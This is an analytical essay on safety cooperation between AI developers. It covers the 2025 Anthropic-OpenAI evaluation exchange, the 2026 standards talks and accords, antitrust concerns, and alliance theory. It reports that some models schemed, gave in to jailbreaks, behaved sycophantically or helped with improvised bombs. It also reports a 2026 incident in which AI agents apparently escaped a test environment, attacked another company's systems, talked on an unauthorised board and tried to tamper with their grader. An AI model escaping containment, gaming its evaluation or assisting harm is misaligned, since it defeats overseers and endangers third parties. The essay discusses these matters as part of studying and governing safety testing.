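Several of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model obeys its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one, the operator gives the model a secret password and the user tries to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. On questions designed to draw out false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

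#### What Anthropic found

Bowman and colleagues relied mainly on an AI agent, a version of Claude, that played users and operators in about 1,250 long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. The researchers judged o3 as well behaved as Anthropic's own models or better. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which both often went along with clearly harmful requests in simulations with some safeguards off, including requests for help with improvised bombs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

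#### How fair the tests were

Neither company claimed that its tests ranked the models fairly. OpenAI tested conflicts between users and operators with prompts from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the prompts probably favored Claude. Anthropic based its fictional blackmail scenarios on Claude's known faults, so they probably favored OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's software, by contrast, passed instructions for using tools as plain text in a format that suited Claude, instead of using OpenAI's method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attribute almost entirely to their own set-up. This resembles the file format problem that delayed A and B by three weeks in the invented safety tests. Having found the problem, the two companies would presumably do better in a second exchange, as the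 learning view predicts. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought shared standards would make another round easier.

#### What each company put at risk

Neither company gave the other its unreleased models or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a rival run a copy. OpenAI also withheld the reasoning its models write before they answer, so Anthropic had to drop the tests that depended on it. OpenAI hides this text from customers too, and has cited competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic shared slightly more than it received, because OpenAI could quote passages of Claude's reasoning in its report, though only what came through the public API.

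Anthropic and OpenAI mainly risked their reputations. Each let the other, a direct competitor, look for embarrassing behaviour in its models with some filters off and publish what it found. Anthropic could have presented the bomb-making conversations as typical of ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have told business customers that Claude refuses most questions, but neither did. Both warned readers that the tests were artificial, and both reported results that favoured the other company.

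But neither company had much chance to cheat. They exchanged results before publication, so each could object to a misreading, and because both reports came out on the same day, an unfair report would probably have drawn an unfair reply. This was a mutual hostage of the kind Williamson described, so the companies' good behaviour is easy to explain without goodwill. The tests were also at some risk because they ran over the API, so each company's questions passed through its rival's computers. A dishonest rival could have saved the questions and trained its next model to pass. Anthropic was already publishing some of its test materials, so it had less to lose than a company that kept them all secret.

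Anthropic and OpenAI both described the exercise as a pilot. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and testers often don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would spread further. Publishing them would also require no trust between rivals.

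### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Less than a month before the two reports came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

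OpenAI was Anthropic's customer and the two companies were not pooling anything, so this hardly counts as an alliance. It is still the only case in this record where one developer publicly punished another for breaking an agreement. Anthropic could enforce the contract's terms by itself, and it could see enough of what OpenAI was doing to decide that OpenAI had broken them. The only penalty was the loss of further business.

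The two companies went ahead with the joint publication despite the dispute. Either the safety researchers had kept their working relationship separate from the commercial quarrel, or both companies thought that withdrawing from a nearly finished project would look bad. The first explanation would fit the trust view, which emphasizes relations between particular people, but the public statements don't show which is correct. A count of alliances would include one successful tie between the two companies that summer and leave out the accusation.

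### The talks of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to restrain the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to cooperation between airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

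OpenAI also said that it, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the model as FINRA, the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

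By 24 September the plan had changed. The companies now meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports, without independent verification, that the labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to the same report, the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

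Nobody had set out how the Authority would punish a member, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest on this point. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A developer that left a private Authority could keep selling its models, and would lose only whatever value customers and governments placed on its membership.

By 4 December 2026, no reliable source had confirmed the Authority's launch or its legal form. The plan had not necessarily failed, because the companies' own target was still weeks or months away. If the Authority is founded as a separate company with its own staff and a board that its members appoint, it will look a little like a joint venture, except that members would share rules instead of profits. The public accounts of the September talks don't show that any of the three companies has given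 another anything the other could misuse.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

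The accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to act against a company that broke them. Even then, enforcement would be up to the government, and if OpenAI skipped its audit, Anthropic would have no claim against it.

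Signing may also have required no changes from the companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already ran controls like these, and that the 308-word text used "should" throughout and set no deadlines. Its author, a firm critic, sees the labs' safety campaign as a way to burden smaller competitors. But if every signatory did already run such controls, keeping the promise is weak evidence of a company's trustworthiness, because a careless or dishonest signatory would have kept it too.

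On 3 December the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of Elon Musk's xAI, met officials to discuss putting the accord into effect. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. These later deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. The meeting was also the signatories' first repeat meeting, though the government called it, and the White House's account doesn't show whether the companies have met without officials.

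### Speaking at the same time

Some of what looks like cooperation is companies acting in parallel. On 30 November 2026, the heads of several labs called within hours of each other for limits on AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Amodei asked Congress to consider compulsory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. None of them made a commitment to a competitor, and Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which suggests he did not expect rivals to keep voluntary promises.

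He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. A delay like that gives rivals time to get ahead. If OpenAI had agreed to wait as well, each company would have been relying on the other, and the six weeks would have tested their relationship. But Anthropic seems to have decided alone, so its rivals had made no commitment that the delay could test.

Most recently, on 4 December, King Charles III hosted executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and those who deploy their systems should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

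### Counting the ties

Ownership connects some of these companies. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic. Such deals can involve far more exposure than anything described so far. Microsoft, for example, obtained rights to use OpenAI's technology. But the investors were also selling the computing power the smaller companies needed. Their stakes may have been mainly a way to pay for research, as with the drug companies that bought shares in small genomics firms. The table covers only what developers did together in the name of safety, plus the dispute over Claude.

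| Tie | Who took part | Promise made to | Exposed to a rival | Repeated | If a company breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies in two rounds | US government | Nothing | Similar promises followed | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum, from 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Each other | Little | Standing body | No announced penalty |
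| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Governments | Nothing | Similar promises followed | No penalty |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 | Forum members | Each other | Possibly flaws in their own models | Standing agreement; use not public | Not public |
| Evaluation exchange, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Each other | Models with some filters relaxed; reputation; test questions | Run as a pilot | Terms not public |
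| OpenAI's use of Claude, to 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Seller and customer | Only what any customer could buy | Continuing until the dispute | Anthropic cut off access |
| White House evaluation framework, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others | US government | Nothing known | New | Terms secret |
| Safety talks, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Each other | Not disclosed | Over several weeks | Not disclosed |
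| Standards Authority, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Each other | Nothing yet | Launch not confirmed | Powers not set out |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | US government | Nothing | Signatories met officials in December | No penalty; the FTC might act |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Six companies at the launch | The public | Nothing | Followed a September meeting | No penalty |

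Five of the eleven are promises to governments or the public, five are arrangements between developers, and one is an ordinary sale that ended badly. Of the arrangements between developers, only the evaluation exchange is known to have given a company something it could have misused against a rival. The information-sharing agreement would be a second if members have used it to warn each other about flaws in their own models.

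In one of these ties, or possibly two, one developer was truly exposed to another. The certain case involved two companies and about six weeks of testing on models that were already on sale.

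## What AI developers' past ties can and cannot replace

A developer gains most from outside testing before it releases a model, while it can still fix what the testers find. Letting a rival test an unreleased model would expose far more than the 2025 exchange did. Suppose two hypothetical developers, X and Y, plan a year of joint research into whether their newest models behave differently when they think someone is watching. Each would run the other's unreleased models and read the reasoning those models write before they answer. X would learn what Y's next model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and could train its own models on the answers. A third developer, Z, may join, and the three share about as much history as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do.

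No study has tested how companies like these protect themselves, so the predictions for X and Y are inferences from research on other industries.

### What the three views predict

On the trust view, goodwill exists between people who have worked together. At X and Y, those people are a few safety researchers who spent about six weeks testing each other's public models. The buyers at Ford and Chrysler reported more trust only after dealing with a supplier's representative for about two years, so six weeks should not change much. The executives who would have to approve the project know each other mainly from summits and signing ceremonies. X and Y are therefore close to strangers, and X should want a joint venture or something equally strong.

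On the information view, X's trust in Y depends on Y's record and on what Y would lose by cheating. Y's record is short and comes from dealings in which Y had little to steal. Cheating would also lose Y little business with X, since safety tests bring in no revenue. Rivalry adds to the risk, because a developer that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead would gain a lot by cheating once and would care less about later exchanges. So X should again want equity, or else strict terms on audits, data deletion and penalties.

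The learning view predicts that X and Y will use a contract again, because their earlier one worked. The new contract would cover technical matters in more detail, such as how one company's software should pass instructions to the other's models, which filters to switch off and when to swap drafts. Earlier research on repeated alliances suggests that a single contract may be enough to set up such procedures. But knowing how to run the tests would not stop Y from training on X's answers.

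| View | Equity | Contract | What X lets Y see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Likely, because few people at X know anyone at Y | Strict, though the researchers may work informally | More if the same researchers run the project |
| Information | Likely if the full project goes ahead | Strict on audits, deletion and penalties | Only what Y would gain little by misusing |
| Learning | Unlikely, because the last exchange had none | Fuller on technical details | Much the same as last time |

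If X and Y sign a contract without shared ownership, that would fit the pattern Gulati found, but the reason could be that their lawyers had last year's contract on file, and not that the firms trust each other.

### A clean record when there was little to steal

In the earlier example, one alliance without cheating was enough to make a contract the better choice, because an opportunist cheated half the time. An opportunist has less reason to cheat when there is little to take. Suppose it behaves well in 95 percent of minor exchanges but still cheats half the time when $100 million is at stake. X again starts out believing that 40 percent of possible partners are opportunists.

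Imagine 1,000 developers that have each been through three minor exchanges. All 600 reliable ones have a clean record. So do about 86 percent (0.95³) of the 400 opportunists, or 343 of them. The chance that a developer with a clean record is an opportunist is therefore

343 / (600 + 343) = 0.36

Three clean exchanges have lowered the probability only from 40 percent to about 36 percent. X's expected loss under a contract is half of that probability times $100 million, or about $18 million. Equity costs X $15 million more than a contract, so equity is still the better choice. By contrast, after three clean alliances with $100 million at stake in each, the expected loss was only about $4 million.

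X would need nine clean minor exchanges before a contract became the better choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have completed one publicly known exchange. Promises to governments add even less, because they put no partner at risk. If opportunists sign these promises and appear to keep them as often as reliable developers do, ten more signatures would not change the 36 percent.

Past ties can also include disputes. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, the two companies disagreed about whether OpenAI had done anything unusual. Honest companies can disagree about terms of service, so such a dispute is only weak evidence of opportunism, but three minor exchanges without problems are also weak evidence of reliability. Suppose X would have such a dispute with one in ten reliable partners and one in five opportunists. A single dispute would then raise the probability that Y is an opportunist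 from 36 to 53 percent, and X's expected loss to about $27 million. A dispute only a sixth more likely with an opportunist than with a reliable partner would be enough to cancel the evidence from all three exchanges.

How a dispute ends matters, as the French lawsuits suggested. Anthropic kept access open for safety tests, and the two companies still published their results together. X might count that in a partner's favour.

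### Honest but careless partners

Y could also harm X without cheating. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. The law firm describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

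The incident bears on competence trust. If Y is going to run X's unreleased model, X needs to know that Y's test environment is secure, and years of friendship between their researchers would not make it more secure.

OpenAI's response is also part of its record. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI paused a form of training called reinforcement learning and slowed its wider development. A partner could take this as a sign that OpenAI acts on its failures, but might have expected any developer to do the same after such a public incident.

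Shared ownership would help with this problem only if it changed where the tests took place. A joint venture with its own secure computers and staff might be better able to contain a model than either parent. If X merely bought shares in Y, the tests would still run in Y's environment.

### Rivals, and groups of rivals

X and Y compete for the same customers, which is unusual among the alliances that researchers have studied. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, examined 208 research alliances that electronics and telecommunications firms began in 1996. Only about 28 were between firms in the same narrowly defined industry, and only about 17 were between firms that had allied in the previous six years. If the two features were unrelated, one would expect about two of the 208 to be between rivals that had allied before.

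The researchers had thought old partners might be willing to do more together even when they competed, but found no sign of it. With only 17 such pairs, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The result gives X no reason to think its one exchange with Y makes wider sharing safe.

Developers have also dealt with each other mostly in groups, which may need different safeguards than pairs do. *Governance in Multilateral R&D Alliances* (Li, Eden and colleagues, 2012) studied 2,423 research alliances, of which 733 had more than two partners. It sorted the three-partner alliances into chains and nets, terms from social exchange theory. Roughly, each member of a chain gives to one partner and receives from another, while members of a net give to the group and receive from it.

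If X tested Y's models, Y tested Z's and Z tested X's, they would form a chain. If all three put their models on a shared testing site, they would form a net. Li and colleagues found that partners were more likely to use equity in nets than in chains. This may be because X would know whom to blame for a leak in a chain, where only one rival has tested its model, while on a shared site either rival could be responsible. They also found that alliances with several partners lasted longer when their form matched what the theory predicted.

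Even if firms X and Y have learned to rely on each other under a contract, bringing in a third firm, Z, might give them a reason to want ownership, because what X knows about Y doesn't help it judge Z.

### Sharing less instead of protecting more

Partners can change the project itself as well as choose between a contract and a joint venture. Oxley and Sampson call the range of activities in an alliance its scope. Their study classed an alliance as narrow if the partners only did research together and broad if they also manufactured or marketed products together. They argue that even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors well enough for them to share knowledge freely. Such firms limit the alliance to activities that reveal little, rather than giving up on working together.

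They list five things that a partner can pick up during joint research:

- hints about the firm's strategy, and about which ideas are feasible
- data for comparing the two firms' performance
- the names of key staff, whom it could hire away
- written knowledge, such as formulas and designs
- skills and routines that people learn by working alongside each other

They think the first three are arguably unavoidable in any research alliance. X and Y would each learn that a certain ability is possible, how far ahead the other is, and which of the other's safety researchers are worth hiring. Partners can better control the last two by dividing the work so that each firm does its part separately and by using suitable contract terms.

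#### What the electronics firms did

The firms in the study seemed to share less with closer rivals. Oxley and Sampson assumed that firms from the same country usually see each other as more direct competitors. They found that 29 percent of alliances between firms from the same country went beyond research, compared with 48 percent of cross-border alliances. Industry leaders, which today would include frontier AI developers almost by definition, were cautious too. Only 27 percent of alliances went beyond research when at least one partner was on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies, compared with 44 percent when neither was.

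The results for firms in the same industry were weaker overall but clear for marketing. Only 3 of the 28 alliances between such firms included joint marketing, compared with 55 of the other 180. Adding joint manufacturing made a joint venture more likely, but adding joint marketing made no clear difference. Oxley and Sampson conclude that firms used ownership to protect themselves when they manufactured together and mostly avoided marketing together if they expected trouble.

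X and Y might divide their project in the same way. A joint venture's managers could supervise the companies' work on each other's models as they would a shared factory. Neither company would gain much by putting its launch dates or customer lists under a joint board, so both would probably keep those to themselves.

In *Choosing Between Safeguards*, Lioukas and Reuer (2020) studied research alliances from a variety of industries to find out when firms narrow the scope and when they use equity. Firms tended to narrow the scope when an alliance had several partners, which makes monitoring harder. Direct competitors tended to choose equity, which Lioukas and Reuer explain as a way to share knowledge under careful monitoring. On this evidence, X and Y would set up a joint venture, but would instead share less if Z joined. By contrast, Oxley and Sampson found that firms in the same industry were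 less likely to choose a joint venture, and that alliances with more than two partners were more likely to. Because the two studies disagree on both points, neither is a safe guide to what X should do.

#### What sharing less would cost

Using the figures from the low-stakes example, suppose X could cut the project down to tests of public models. Only $30 million would then be at risk, and X's expected loss under a contract would fall from about $18 million to about $5.5 million. But X would also learn less from the smaller project. If that made the project worth $8 million less to X, the total cost would be $13.5 million, which is below the $15 million that equity would cost, so X should share less. If it made the project worth $12 million less, the total would be $17.5 million, and X should do the full project as a joint venture.

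This assumes that a joint venture prevents all cheating. Based on Oxley and Sampson's argument, some risk would probably remain between rivals. If that risk were a 5 percent chance of losing $100 million, the joint venture would cost X $20 million in all, and sharing less would be better in both cases.

The 2025 exchange was narrow in just this way, since it covered only public models. In its account of the work with OpenAI, Anthropic says it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's top reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the connection that Anthropic's tools supported best. The researchers were also somewhat reassured that the models had been in use for a while, which made further major surprises unlikely. That was good for the public, but it also means the exchange covered the models where a rival had the least left to discover.

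The companies still gained new ideas for tests. Anthropic's researchers pointed out that nobody can try every useful scenario alone, and each side could learn from the other's choices without seeing a secret model. But the companies could not warn each other before release. They would have to expose much more to each other to do that, and the 2025 exchange doesn't show how they would behave with that much to gain.

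Developers could get early warnings without showing unreleased models to a rival. In the essay that Holland & Knight discuss, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside each company with access like an employee's. Government testers have already seen some models before release. An evaluator that sells no competing model has less reason to misuse what it sees, so X could permit closer inspection without trusting Y. But X would have to trust the evaluator to keep secrets, and X's researchers would learn less about Y's methods than by running the tests themselves.

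### Rivals may avoid joint ownership for legal reasons

X and Y may work together without equity for legal reasons, so the lack of equity does not prove that they trust each other. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Oxley and Sampson note that American authorities generally look more closely at joint ventures than at alliances without equity. If X expected a joint venture with Y to add $5 million in legal costs, equity would cost $20 million more than a contract. X expects to lose only $18 million by relying on a contract, so it would choose a contract even if it did not trust Y.

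Oxley and Sampson doubted that antitrust law explained their findings, partly because American laws of 1984 and 1993 protect some joint research and production. Courts must weigh such a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, and members of a registered venture risk paying only their victims' actual losses, not three times as much. They also argued that if antitrust were the main concern, rivalry should affect the use of joint ventures more consistently than it affects an alliance's scope, and in general it did not. Still, in several of their models, rivals in the same industry were less likely to choose a joint venture. Fear of the authorities would produce that result, so it may have played some part.

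#### The waiver and the lawsuit

AI developers disagree about how much the law limits them. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. But Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

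On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their paid subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence of an agreement is that Amodei's rivals publicly supported his essay on the day he published it. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down collectively, but not to a company doing so on its own for safety.

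The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it may have little bearing on joint testing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. It cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that sharing technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if companies designed the arrangement properly. The statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of AI development, model capabilities or release timing.

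X and Y's project would fall between the two. Sharing a trick that gets past a model's safety training is like sharing a computer virus's signature. But X can't test Y's unreleased model without learning what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and competitors normally have to be careful about sharing that information.

American officials have doubted that the companies need special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. If they are right, X and Y could probably find a lawful way to test each other's models. But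 an official's reassurance does not stop customers from suing, and a cautious lawyer might still advise against a joint venture.

Congress may change the antitrust rules. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on AI security. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A source told Claims Journal that this proposal was already in the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports only an attempt to add it.

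In mid-November X and Y could not yet count on protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an exemption was needed. Lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the defence bill that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections and take control in January.

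The legal risk also makes a project's narrow scope harder to interpret. Mondaq advises companies to define any safety project narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. A developer that followed this advice would share about as little as one that feared its partner, so an outsider could not tell the two apart.

### Little to own, and some ownership already

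Partners in a joint venture usually have something to sell. Corning and Saint-Gobain, for example, could share the profits from their cooktops. X and Y would produce test results and a report, which they would probably publish for free. Shares in their venture would earn no return and be worth too little for the threat of losing them to deter cheating.

Similar alliances in other industries rarely use joint ventures either. Among the European technology alliances, joint ventures were rarest in research that built on one partner's technology. Testing Y's model is more like that kind of project than like founding a cooktop company. If nearly nine in ten such alliances use a contract regardless of who the partners are, a contract between X and Y is little evidence of special trust.

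The developers could own a secure testing site together. It would need computers, guards and staff whom neither developer could recall at will, much like the engineers Sumitomo sent to its venture with Read-Rite. The rules about staff and access would protect X more than a share of the profits would, and a non-profit body could adopt the same rules. If they used one, a database that recorded only joint ventures and shareholdings might list X and Y's project as having no equity, even though it had most of a joint venture's safeguards.

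Google already has a stake in Anthropic through its investment. Suppose that stake were a tenth of the company, an invented figure. If Google misused a secret in a way that cost Anthropic $100 million, the stake would lose about $10 million in value. In the earlier example a partner could gain $30 million by cheating, so this loss alone would not deter Google, but it would reduce the future business that must be at risk from $30 million to $20 million. Google could therefore work with Anthropic on safety under a plain contract and still have a financial reason not to cheat.

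Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google a reason to protect Anthropic, but it gives Anthropic no similar reason to protect Google, and it does not protect OpenAI. OpenAI might worry that secrets it shared with Anthropic would reach Google, although owning shares does not by itself give an investor access to a company's secrets. If the three companies began testing each other's unreleased models under a contract, a researcher would probably record a new alliance without equity and miss that Google already had money at risk in one of its partners.
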